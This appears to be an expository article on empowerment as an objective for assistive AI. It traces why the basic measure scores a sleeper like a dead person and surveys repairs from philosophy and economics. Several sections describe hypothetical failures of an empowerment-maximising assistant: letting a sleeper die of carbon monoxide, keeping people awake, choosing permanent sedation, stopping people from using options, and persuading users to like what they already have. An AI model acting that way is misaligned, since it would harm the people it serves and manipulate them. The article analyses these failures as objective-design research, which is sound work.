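# Measuring human empowerment so that temporary incapacity does not count as death

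## Why a sleeping person scores like a dead one

Empowerment, in the technical sense, measures how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a person, can affect later states of the world through its actions. It is measured in bits. An agent with zero bits makes no difference whatever it does, an agent with one bit can reliably choose between two futures, and an agent with two bits can choose among four. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 in two papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. Other researchers have since proposed it as an objective for AI systems that assist people. This is attractive because an assistant that tries to raise or preserve a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what the person wants, only to keep them able to do things.

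A sleeping person can do nothing for the moment, so the basic form of the measure gives them a score of zero, the same as a dead person.

### States, actions and time

Work on empowerment usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, a simple model of sequential decisions. At each time step, the world is in one of a list of possible states. A state is a full description of whatever the model tracks, such as where a person is and whether the door is locked. The agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. These probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so the state must include anything about the past that affects the future.

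Most such models also contain a reward, a number for how much the agent values each state. Empowerment doesn't need one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler model for a different measure, with only states, actions, transitions and a discount factor, and that model is enough here. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. If a step is an hour and γ is 0.99, something worth 1 now is worth 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, after a wait of eight hours. If γ is 0.9, it is worth only about 0.43 after the same wait. Basic empowerment doesn't use discounting, but several of the proposed repairs do.

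In the model, death is an absorbing state, which the world never leaves once it enters. Turner and colleagues call this a terminal state and define it as one where every action leads back to the same state with certainty. In one of their examples, the video game Pac-Man, when the ghosts kill the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there.

### From channel capacity to a count of options

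The definition of empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal sent and the later state as the signal received. The more an observer could infer about the action from that state, the more influence the action had.

Entropy, H(X), measures in bits how uncertain an outcome X is before anyone observes it:

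H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair draw from four cards has 2. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S′ is the difference between the two:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

This is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. Its value depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always did the same thing would convey nothing, however much it could have done. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any distribution over actions, p(a), can produce. Empowerment in a state s is the capacity of the channel that starts there:

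E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, stress that the measure concerns what an agent could do, and that the action distribution that attains the maximum is different from the one the agent acts on. Someone who sits in an armchair all evening therefore keeps a full score, because they could get up. A sleeper scores zero because they are unable to act.

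In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula collapses into a count. Knowing the action leaves no doubt about the state, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information is simply H(S′). Entropy is largest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by spreading its choices evenly over the states it can reach. If there are k of them, each has probability 1/k, and the result is

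E(s) = log₂ k

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with an agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stay put. On open ground it can reach five cells in one step, which gives a score of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a dead end of their maze it can reach only two, which gives 1 bit. The number of actions does not matter in itself. In their example, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control.

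Noise lowers the score. Suppose a person has two buttons for two lamps, and each button lights the wrong lamp one time in ten. The person can still light either lamp, but the capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of 1, because the lamp that lights doesn't reliably show which button was pressed. When the result does not depend on the action at all, the capacity is zero, however uncertain the future is. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) gives the simplest case, in which every action leads to the same next state.

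Versions of the measure differ in where the channel ends. In the 2005 papers, it ends at the agent's sensors, so influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), it ends at the states of the world. A sound sleeper who neither acts nor perceives in the coming hour scores zero for that hour on either version. The basic form, momentary empowerment, uses only the single action available now, but both versions also allow for several actions in a row.

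### How the measure came to apply to people

In their 2005 papers, Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a general-purpose drive that could guide an organism or a robot without a task. They argued that plenty of sugar helps a bacterium, high social status helps a chimpanzee, and money helps a person because each brings more options.

This drive also brought an aversion to death. In a footnote about adding a predator to the maze, Klyubin and colleagues suggested assuming that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues later went further, writing that from the standpoint of the measure, vanishing empowerment "is equivalent to the agent's death". This equivalence causes little trouble for an agent that never sleeps, but a sleeping person can have zero empowerment and still be alive.

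Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to the people a robot serves. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Salge and Polani doubted that anyone could build a robot that understands "harm", so they proposed that the robot instead choose actions that maximise the human's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot, and the robot's best position is in the beam, where its body blocks the laser and lets the person pass. They also describe a computer game in which a companion character, guided by the same idea, tries to kill enemies that are about to shoot the player.

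The companion needs no separate rule against letting the player die, because death would remove all the player's options and lower the score to zero. But if a person's score is already zero, death doesn't lower it, so this objective gives the companion no reason to prevent it.

A mild version of the problem appears in the same simulations. A safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever it is close to a human, and the robot's own empowerment then drops to zero, which Salge and Polani elsewhere treat as the mark of breakdown or death. But the shutdown depends on distance, so it should end when the human walks away.

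Assistance through empowerment is still a current idea. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes it as a proposed universal objective for assistive AI that needs no particular goal, and names homes and hospitals as promising settings. People sleep in both, and hospitals also sedate some patients.

### Four people, one hour at a time

In an invented example, each step is one hour and there are four people. The first is awake and can choose one of four lasting outcomes, such as which of four towns to settle in for good. The second is asleep and will face the same choice after eight hours. The third is sedated and will wake to that choice only if the assistant acts, for example by giving a drug that reverses the sedative. The fourth is dead. The second person is in a state of temporary incapacity, a period in which someone's actions have no effect on the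 world, after which they do again. The third person's incapacity is temporary only if the assistant acts to end it.

| Starting state | Effect of the person's action in the next hour | What can follow | Momentary empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Brings about one of four outcomes | The outcome lasts | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Asleep | None | Waking after eight hours, then the four-way choice | 0 bits |
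| Sedated | None | Waking and the four-way choice, if the assistant acts | 0 bits |
| Dead | None | Nothing further | 0 bits |

The sleeper's state has to include the number of hours of sleep remaining. Every action leads from "eight hours left" to "seven hours left", so only one state is reachable and empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. The result is the same whether the sleeper has four actions in the model that all do nothing or a single action, lying still.

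A sedated patient has two possible next states, sedated and awake, and which one occurs depends on the assistant. The usual calculation treats the assistant's behaviour as part of the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, for instance, average over the robot's actions before they compute the human's capacity. Suppose the assistant gives the drug with probability one half, whatever the patient does. The next state then has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the patient's action does not reduce it, so the patient's empowerment is zero.

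The example is simplified, since real sleepers wake when a smoke alarm goes off and real decisions about where to live are rarely final. Because the four outcomes are permanent, they are also absorbing states, and a person who had already settled in one of the towns would score zero too. This happens because the example ends at the choice, and the comparison is only between the four starting states.

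An assistant could act on these scores using a common greedy procedure that Salge and Polani describe. For each available action, it predicts the next state and computes the empowerment there, then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose carbon monoxide is filling the sleeper's bedroom and the assistant can either open a window or do nothing. If it opens the window, the person sleeps for seven more hours, and if it does nothing, the person dies. Both states score zero, so the procedure gives no reason to open the window. The assistant would also try to keep the person up at bedtime, because staying awake scores 2 bits and falling asleep scores zero. It would try as hard to prevent a nap as it would to prevent a death.

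Salge and Polani recognised the general weakness but did not discuss it in connection with sleep. They called the horizon, the number of future steps over which empowerment is calculated, a critical limitation, because a short horizon gives the wrong score to anything that is bad for a person at first but good in the long run. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that they score single states for comparison, whereas a deployed objective would aggregate over the states that the robot's behaviour leads to, which can change how that behaviour scores. Both points are fair, and some of the repairs start from them. These repairs can work because the model already distinguishes the three cases, although momentary empowerment uses only the first step of its transitions. Sleep leads to waking in eight steps, sedation leads to waking through the assistant, and death leads to no other state.

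### Three tests for a repair

A repaired measure should meet three conditions:

1. It ranks sleep above death.
2. It charges a sensible price for lost time.
3. It needs no explicit preferences, meaning information about what this particular person wants.

A designer could easily rank sleep above death by adding a fixed bonus for having a pulse. This would be cheating, because the sleeper would then score the same as someone who will never wake.

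No single penalty for lost time is correct, but it should grow with the length of the incapacity, and a night's sleep should lower the score only slightly. A measure that gave the sleeper the full 2 bits however long the incapacity lasted would score a ten-year coma the same as a nap. One that gave the sleeper a thousandth of a bit would rank sleep above death, but an assistant guided by it would still try to keep people awake. If discounting is the only penalty, the sleeper's 2 bits, eight hours away, are worth about 1.85 bits at γ = 0.99 per hour, which looks tolerable, and 0.86 at γ = 0.9, which looks too low for one night's sleep.

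The main reason for using empowerment is to avoid having to know what people want, although explicit preferences would make the problem much easier, since most people, asked in the evening, would say that they want to wake up in the morning. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues against inferring what people want, on the grounds that they may act poorly by the standard of their own stated goals, may not know their goals, and may change them, and that an assistant that optimises a mistaken guess can do real damage. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise work from goals that a person might have, arguing that actual goals change and that observers cannot reliably identify them. Whether this avoids using preferences is open to argument, since even a list of possible goals has to be drawn up somehow. Inferring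 what a sleeping or sedated person wants is harder still, because there is no present behaviour to go on.

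## Abilities that last through sleep, from Aristotle to current philosophy

Momentary empowerment does not count what a sleeper could do once awake. Yet people ordinarily regard a sleeping pianist as still able to play the piano, and nobody has to relearn their own language each morning. Philosophers have long tried to describe such lasting abilities. Their work suggests a first repair to the measure, which is to score the abilities a person keeps during sleep instead of the effects they can have in the next hour.

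In the fourth century BC, Aristotle compared sleep to knowledge that isn't being used. In *De Anima (On the Soul)* he was trying to define the soul, which for him was whatever makes a natural body a living one, and he needed a sense in which it is present even when its owner is doing nothing. Someone who has learned geometry, for example, has that knowledge all day but uses it only now and then. Waking, he wrote, corresponds to using knowledge, and sleeping to "knowledge possessed but not employed". Both presuppose a soul. In *On Sleep and Sleeplessness*, he added that inanimate bodies neither sleep nor wake, because a body without a soul has no potential for perception. On this view death differs from sleep in kind, because a sleeper still has the capacity to perceive and a corpse does not.

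Aristotle's comparison doesn't explain how to tell whether someone still has an unused capacity, and a measure needs a test for that.

### General and specific abilities

Modern philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) credits to Honoré (1964) and Mele (2003). A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. The same player, miles from any court, has only the general ability. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle 2022) quotes Mele's own example, in which Mele was able to golf but not just then, because he was in his office and it was too small to hold a golf course.

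In both examples the missing thing is outside the person, but it can also be inside. Clarke's *I Didn't Think of That* gives the example of the guitarist Richard Thompson, sound asleep with a guitar in the room. Thompson keeps his general ability to play but lacks the specific ability to play at that moment. Clarke equates specific ability with what J. L. Austin called the "all-in" sense of "can", in which a person has both the ability and the opportunity, here and now.

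Momentary empowerment measures only a person's specific abilities during the next time step, so it is correctly zero for the sleeping guitarist. But specific ability is the wrong thing for an assistant to protect.

According to Kittle, we test for a general ability by considering whether the person would succeed in certain hypothetical circumstances, rather than in their present situation. The choice of circumstances partly defines the ability. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. One needs a particular song, another needs heavy metal, a third needs classical music, and the fourth can use any music. Their abilities differ because each person succeeds in a different range of circumstances.

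The obvious circumstance to suppose for a sleeper is that they are awake. Kittle also remarks that having a general ability entails being alive, so the dead would have no abilities at all. This would rank the sleeper above the dead person, as a repaired measure must, provided there is a good reason to suppose the sleeper awake but not to suppose the dead person alive.

### Whether sleep blocks an ability or removes it

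Under a simple test for ability that goes back to G. E. Moore in 1912, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) describes two kinds of case in which this test gives the wrong result.

An ability can be masked, which means that something stops a person from exercising it without taking it away. The term comes from work on dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility. A glass packed in polystyrene is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility, so the glass wouldn't break if someone struck it. Michael Fara applied the idea to abilities in 2008. A gymnast who is drunk or on a rocking boat might try a handstand and fall over, but she hasn't lost the ability to do one.

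Sleep looks more like what Vetter and Jaster call an averted attempt than like a mask, because a mask makes an attempt fail and a sleeper makes no attempt. Their example, from Peter van Inwagen, is Betty, who is in a coma and can't raise her arm. She would still raise it if she tried, since she could try only if she were out of the coma, and then nothing would stop her. She therefore passes the simple test for an ability that, in one good sense, she lacks. A dead person seems to pass it too, since a dead person who tried to raise an arm would have to be alive, and would then probably succeed. If so, the test can't distinguish sleep from death.

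Fara's stricter replacement defines an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. He holds that nothing can be disposed to behave in a certain way under conditions it cannot be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall so that it can't fall is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Likewise, Betty can't try to raise her arm, so on this account she has no ability to raise it. This excludes the dead, but it also appears to exclude sleepers, who can't try anything until they wake. Clarke objected in 2009 that whether a ball is bouncy shouldn't depend on whether someone has nailed it up.

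Kadri Vihvelin's answer, as Vetter and Jaster apply it to Betty, distinguishes two ways a coma could work. It might disable the mechanism that turns an attempt into a raised arm, in which case Betty has lost the ability. Or it might leave that mechanism intact and only prevent her from trying, in which case Vihvelin says Betty has the ability in some contexts and lacks it in others. Vetter and Jaster think the same problem then arises for mental abilities. They imagine a coma that stops all of Betty's mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one state to another. They argue that there is a very good sense in which she can't then add 279 and 315 in her head, because someone with an ability must be able to start the action.

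A measure can leave that dispute open. Both sides accept that the mechanism can survive while its owner is unable to start it. Latent capacity, an ability that a person keeps while unable to exercise it, requires only that the mechanism survive, which it does in ordinary sleep but not in death.

### Scoring a person by the best intervention

One way to turn latent capacity into a number is to imagine someone removing the obstacle and to compute empowerment afterwards. Let M be a set of permitted interventions, such as shaking a person awake or giving a drug, together with the option of doing nothing. Write m(s) for the state that results when someone applies intervention m in state s. The person's latent capacity is then

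L(s) = max over m in M of E(m(s))

where E is momentary empowerment, as before. If an intervention works only some of the time, the designer can average over its possible results. A drug that wakes a patient three times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 bits. The formula is an illustration built for the example of the four people. It isn't a measure that any of these philosophers proposed.

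Suppose M contains shaking and a drug that reverses the sedative. The person who is awake needs neither and scores 2 bits for having a choice among four options. Shaking gives the sleeper the same choice, and the drug gives it to the sedated patient, so both also score 2 bits. Death is an absorbing state that nothing in M can undo, so the dead person scores zero.

The greedy assistant now opens the window when carbon monoxide fills the bedroom, because the person has 2 bits while asleep and would have none if dead. It also has no reason to keep anyone up at bedtime, since falling asleep no longer lowers the score. Neither decision requires knowing which of the four towns the person would choose.

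### How the permitted interventions decide the score

The result depends heavily on what M contains. Suppose two more people, one in a coma that surgery would end and one who died an hour ago in a condition that some future medicine could reverse. Each would wake to the same four-way choice, and every intervention that could help them works.

| What M permits | Asleep | Sedated | Treatable coma | Dead for an hour |
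|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, light and shaking | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Today's drugs and surgery as well | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Any medicine that may ever exist | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With the narrowest set, the coma patient scores the same as a corpse, so an assistant has no reason to keep the patient alive until a surgeon arrives. With the widest, an assistant could let someone die without lowering that person's score, as long as some later doctor could repair the body. The middle row looks right, but it makes a person's score depend on the state of medicine. Someone in a given coma might have scored zero in 1950 and would score 2 bits today with the same brain. The legal definition of death raises a similar difficulty because it depends on whether a loss of function is irreversible.

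Kittle discusses an objection of the same form. If any circumstances can define an ability, then a mediocre tennis player has the ability to beat a grand slam champion when the champion is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts this as a real ability but distinguishes it from the ability to beat a champion under normal conditions. That answer works in conversation, where people can make clear which circumstances they mean. But an assistant with a single score to raise needs a single set of interventions, and Kittle's account allows many.

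A wide M also distorts the scores of people who are awake. If it includes five years of training or a large gift of money, a person's score measures what others could enable them to do. In a later chapter of *De Anima*, Aristotle distinguishes someone who could learn grammar from someone who has learned it but isn't using it. Only the second person has a latent capacity in the relevant sense. Vihvelin's two kinds of coma suggest a similar distinction. M could include interventions that let a person try again and exclude those that build or rebuild the mechanism. This is probably the most principled way to choose M, and it rules out training and most imaginable resurrections.

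The boundary is still blurred. An operation that relieves pressure on the brain lets the patient try again, but one that also repairs damaged tissue partly rebuilds the mechanism. When someone freezes a body in the hope of later revival, people disagree about whether the mechanism has survived.

### A person who never wakes

Permanent sedation is a harder problem, because choosing M more carefully doesn't solve it. The formula depends on what would happen if someone intervened, whether or not anyone ever does. Suppose the assistant could give the reversal drug at any hour but never does. The patient still scores 2 bits every hour until they die, so the measure includes no penalty for lost time.

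The score can even favour sedation. Suppose an awake person has a one-in-a-million chance each day of dying in an accident, and a sedated person in perfect care has none. Over forty years, the awake person's chance of accidental death reaches about 1.5 per cent, which lowers their expected score to about 1.97 bits, while the sedated person's stays at 2 bits. Although the difference is small, an assistant that only maximises the score will choose sedation.

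The problem in the example gets worse when we look a little further ahead. An awake person's empowerment drops to zero once they pick a town, while a sedated person keeps all four towns open indefinitely. The example exaggerates the drop, but many real choices, such as selling a house or having a child, close off other options. An assistant that protects unused options therefore has a reason to stop people from using them.

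A natural reply comes from the capability approach, a way of judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed it. Robeyns (2014), in *[CA03] Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1* discusses Nussbaum's division of capabilities into basic, internal and combined. Basic capabilities are the inborn equipment from which abilities develop. Internal capabilities are developed abilities, such as being able to read or argue a case. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with outside conditions that allow the person to use them.

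In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum explained that the capabilities she called essential were combined capabilities, "the combination of internal formation with external possibility". An educated adult who would go to prison for criticising the government has the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one.

In these terms, the intervention measure roughly measures internal capability. A permanently sedated person keeps their internal capability but loses their combined capability, because their circumstances include an assistant that will never give them the drug. If the assistant's task were to protect combined capability, permanent sedation would count as a serious loss. This seems right, since the person loses the chance to use abilities they still have.

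But opportunities depend on the time. A sleeper has no opportunity to choose a town at three in the morning. If combined capability requires an opportunity within the next hour, the sleeper's combined capability is zero again. If an opportunity at any future time is enough, someone who will wake in ten years has as much combined capability as someone who will wake in ten minutes. Anyone who wants a rule between these two has to decide how far ahead to look and how much to deduct for delay.

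General ability also leaves unclear whether someone who never wakes keeps their abilities. Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if it depends only on a person's internal condition. Clarke notes that the sleeping Thompson lacks the narrow ability to play, although he keeps the general one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Vihvelin can allow this. A person who lacks a narrow ability at one moment may still have the general ability because they have the narrow one at most other times. This works well for someone who sleeps eight hours a day. For someone sedated at forty and never woken, the answer depends on which other times count, because they had the narrow ability for most of their past but will never have it again.

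For the score to fall under permanent sedation, it must be calculated from a forecast of what the assistant will actually do, rather than from the best permitted intervention. If the assistant will give the waking drug tomorrow with probability q, the patient's expected empowerment after that decision is 2q bits, which is 2 if the drug is certain, 1 if it depends on a coin toss and 0 if it will never be given. This gives the assistant a reason to wake the patient, but it also makes the score depend again on circumstances outside the patient.

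### The temporarily unconscious in the ethics of killing

Moral philosophers have discussed sleeping people mostly in arguments about abortion. Both sides look for the feature of a person that makes killing them wrong, and a theory that picks a feature sleepers lack implies that killing sleepers is acceptable. Some proposed features depend on what the person wants, so they are relevant to whether empowerment can be measured without considering preferences.

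In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) first suggested that having a right to a thing means roughly that if a person wants it, others have an obligation not to deprive them of it. He saw that this fails for people who are asleep, drugged or in a temporary coma. If they have no desires at the time, taking their car or killing them wouldn't violate their rights. So he extended the account to cover what a person would want now if they weren't temporarily unconscious, and made similar exceptions for people who are emotionally unbalanced or whom others have conditioned.

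Tooley added that his argument really rests on the conceptual capability that a desire requires. For the right to life, this is the concept of oneself as a continuing subject of experiences. His abstract for another version of *Abortion and infanticide* refers to the physical basis of the psychological capacities on which the right depends. A sleeper still has the concept and the brain that supports it, and an observer can establish this without knowing what the sleeper wants. This part of the theory is close to latent capacity. But the full account refers to what the person would want, and by using the word "temporarily" it assumes the distinction between sleep and permanent loss that a measure has to draw.

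David Boonin, in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003), kept an account based on desires but changed what counts as having one. He distinguished occurrent desires, which a person is conscious of at the moment, from dispositional desires, which a person holds without thinking about them, as most people hold the desire to go on living while they do the washing-up. Sleepers keep their dispositional desires. Boonin also appealed to ideal desires, roughly those a person would have if properly informed, which lets his account cover people whose actual wishes rest on a mistake.

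The advocacy group Secular Pro-Life objects to Boonin's account with the case of Alice, a baby born in a temporary coma because of a brain injury before birth. She has never been conscious, so it is hard to see what desires she could have retained. The case is also difficult for a measure of retained abilities, because Alice has had no chance to acquire many. Boonin's account gives the right answer for a sleeping adult, but it relies on preferences, so an assistant that used it would need to know, or assume, that the sleeper wants to live.

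Patrick Lee and Robert George, whom *Philosophical aspects of the abortion debate* cites in a note on this dispute, don't appeal to desires. They argue that a human being has a natural capacity for thought and choice from the beginning of life, because of the kind of being it is, even if it can't use that capacity for years. Sleeping adults can't use theirs immediately either, and nobody concludes that they have lost their moral standing. This account distinguishes sleepers, and Alice, from the dead. But it is too uniform to be the basis for a score, because a person keeps the natural capacity through a nap, a ten-year coma or permanent sedation. An assistant that protected it would have a reason to keep people alive but no reason to wake them. Lee and George were explaining why killing is wrong, which doesn't require a quantity that falls as time is lost.

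In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) argued that killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of the activities, projects, experiences and enjoyments that would otherwise have made up their life. The wrong of killing a sleeper therefore depends on the sleeper's future rather than on anything they have now. Marquis argued against theories based on desire by pointing out that killing sleeping or unconscious people is seriously wrong whether or not they want anything at the time. He also argued that people want to live because life contains good things, rather than those things being good because people want them. Otherwise, changing a person's desires would be enough to make an early death painless to them, which he called absurd.

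This account handles permanent sedation better than one based on latent capacity does. A sleeper has nearly the same future as someone who is awake, minus the hours until morning. An assistant that permanently sedates someone takes away almost everything that killing them would, even though their abilities remain intact.

Marquis requires that the future be valuable to the person who would live it, but the sleeper doesn't need to have a desire. He counts what the person values now and what they would come to value later, and he accepts that someone incurably ill, who faces pain and despair and wishes to die, may lose no valuable future by dying. An assistant that follows him must therefore either learn what would make a future good for a particular person or measure something else about the future, such as how many options it contains.

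## Counting options without knowing what anyone wants, from 1979

It seems possible to count the options in a person's future without judging which are good. Economists have studied such counts for decades in work on how to compare menus, or opportunity sets, which are collections of options from which someone will later choose one. In a deterministic world, momentary empowerment ranks people exactly as a count of reachable states does, so the economists' results apply to it.

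### Why people might want a longer menu

In standard economic theory, a menu is worth as much as the best option on it. Someone who would choose teaching from a list of twenty careers loses nothing if the other nineteen disappear. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, allowed for people who would mind losing the other options. For them, a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be strictly better than either alone. If only the best option mattered, combining menus could never help, because that option would already be on one of them.

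Kreps traced the value of the extra options to uncertainty about one's own future tastes. If taste j has probability pⱼ and gives option a the value uⱼ(a), a menu M is worth

V(M) = Σ pⱼ × (max over a in M of uⱼ(a))

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010), a survey of this literature, uses the example of Jill, a graduate who can't tell whether she will prefer teaching or civil engineering. Suppose the two tastes are equally likely, and the career she turns out to prefer is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. Either career alone is worth 7 on average. Keeping both open is worth 10, so having the choice adds 3.

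In Kreps's model, people have a menu before they choose from it, and the menu's value, V, doesn't depend on what they do in between. If Jill sleeps during that time, her menu keeps its full value, because the value comes from a choice she has yet to make. For the same reason, the formula includes no penalty for a long wait.

This approach infers a person's possible tastes and their probabilities from the choices that person makes between menus. Even those choices don't settle them, because a likely taste held weakly can add as much to the sum as an unlikely taste held strongly. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that earlier models therefore can't distinguish tastes from beliefs about them. To separate them, he uses evidence on how a person's choices between menus vary with the information they have. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences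 with a Unique Subjective State Space*, had already obtained a unique set of possible tastes by studying a richer range of choices. An assistant could do the same only by observing its user closely, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Three axioms that leave only a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how much freedom a menu offers, rather than how useful that freedom is. They proposed three axioms, which in plain words are:

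- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Only a ranking by the number of options satisfies all of these axioms, though each looks harmless on its own. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this ranking a "naive principle".

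The drink menus {tea, coffee} and {milk, juice} must tie. Tea alone ties with milk alone, by the first axiom, and adding coffee to both preserves the tie, so {tea, coffee} ties with {milk, coffee}. Coffee alone also ties with juice alone, so adding milk to both shows that {milk, coffee} ties with {milk, juice}. The same steps work for any two menus of equal length. A longer menu must beat a shorter one because {tea, coffee} beats {tea}, so with water added to both, {tea, coffee, water} beats {tea, water}, which ties with every other pair.

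By weakening the other axioms, Foster showed that the result depends mainly on treating all one-option menus alike. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If they also let the ranking of two menus change when a shared option is removed, the count can stop at a ceiling, so that an eleventh option, for example, adds nothing. Even then, no possible ranking depends on anything except the number of options.

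This is also why a sleeper and a dead person tie on momentary empowerment: each has a menu of one for the next hour.

A designer could try to break the tie by counting the dead as having no options at all. *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides by Ryan (2012), extends freedom rankings to the empty menu and places it below all others. The sleeper would then rank above the dead person, but so would someone who will never wake, so this method again rewards merely being alive. If the score is the logarithm of the number of options, having none gives a score of minus infinity, so any chance of death, however small, would make a person's expected score minus infinity.

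Pattanaik and Xu's theorem gives only a ranking of menus. Scoring a menu of k options as k, k² or log₂ k produces the same ranking, but how much an extra option adds depends on the score. The theorem therefore supports the claim that four options offer more freedom than three, but not the claim that losing 2 bits is twice as bad as losing 1.

### Sen's objection to counting

Sen replied in the same volume of the journal, in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). Foster gives an example based on that reply. One menu has a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another has a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting the options gives both menus the same score, but everyone would prefer any option on the first to any option on the second, so it is hard to believe that the two menus offer the same freedom.

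Three years earlier, in the lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) had criticised economists' standard assumption that only the best option matters, so that a consumer who loses every option except their favourite is exactly as well off as before. He thought that having a choice could be valuable in itself. But he also thought that combining different capabilities into one measure requires weights, and that choosing them is "inescapably evaluational".

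His objection is especially serious when some of the options are ways of dying. Suppose someone has taken a fatal poison, and their last action determines which of eight rooms they will die in. If the model has a separate state for death in each room, this person has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while the healthy person choosing among four towns has 2.

### Reasonable preferences and diversity

Several later proposals try to account for the worth of options without relying on one person's present wishes. A common approach considers all the preferences a person might reasonably have. Foster's version, effective freedom, ranks one menu at least as high as another if, under every permitted preference, its best option is at least as good as the other's. In his example, Kamala wants films with plenty of dancing on some nights and fights on others. A menu with the film that has the most dancing and the film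 that has the most fighting ranks above a menu of two films in between, although the menus are the same size and nobody knows what mood she will be in.

The result depends on which preferences the designer permits. If the designer permits only one, menus are ranked by their best option, as in standard theory. If the designer permits every logically possible preference, two menus can be compared only when one contains the other. The great and the dismal menus then can't be compared, because some conceivable person prefers dismal things.

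Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to give each preference a probability and average over them, which makes all menus comparable. His formula is the same as the one for V above. Foster shows that it can reproduce Pattanaik and Xu's count if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. Under these assumptions, if the five options are four towns and death, one in five rankings puts death first, and being dead has an average value of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as living in any one of the towns.

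Since that is absurd, the permitted preferences should be reasonable ones, but economists and philosophers disagree about what makes a preference reasonable. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reviews the candidates, which include preferences that are reasonable by some objective standard, those the person might come to have, and those that a certain share of society holds. Constanze Binder proposes deriving reasonable preferences from the person's deeper values or identities. Costella points out that this requires information that is hard to collect and that people may not have even about themselves.

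Using people's actual preferences instead creates a different problem. Costella describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government bans medical education, then adjusts and comes to prefer farming. Under a ranking based on whether he can get his favourite option, the ban leaves him no worse off. Costella argues that actual preferences can still work if they are used to judge how far a menu lets someone express themselves. The simpler ranking would be dangerous in an assistant that can influence its user, because the assistant could raise the user's score by persuading them to like what they already have.

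Other proposals count only options that differ from one another. Foster mentions Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert's 1993 suggestion that a measure should reflect how dissimilar the options are, rather than how many there are. Eight nearly identical houses then count for less, but the measure needs a definition of distance between options. Distance in metres requires no knowledge of what people want, but it makes the two sides of a prison wall count as almost the same place. To count them as very different, a designer has to know that people care about being free to leave.

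### How much a measure assumes

These proposals fall on a scale, according to how much information about people's wants each one uses.

| What the measure needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Only a list of distinct states | Pattanaik and Xu's count, or momentary empowerment |
| A goal prior shared by everyone | Arrow's average, with probabilities that the designer chooses |
| Statistics about what people generally want | A count of options that a given share of society would choose |
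| Explicit preferences | Kreps's formula, with tastes inferred from one person's choices |

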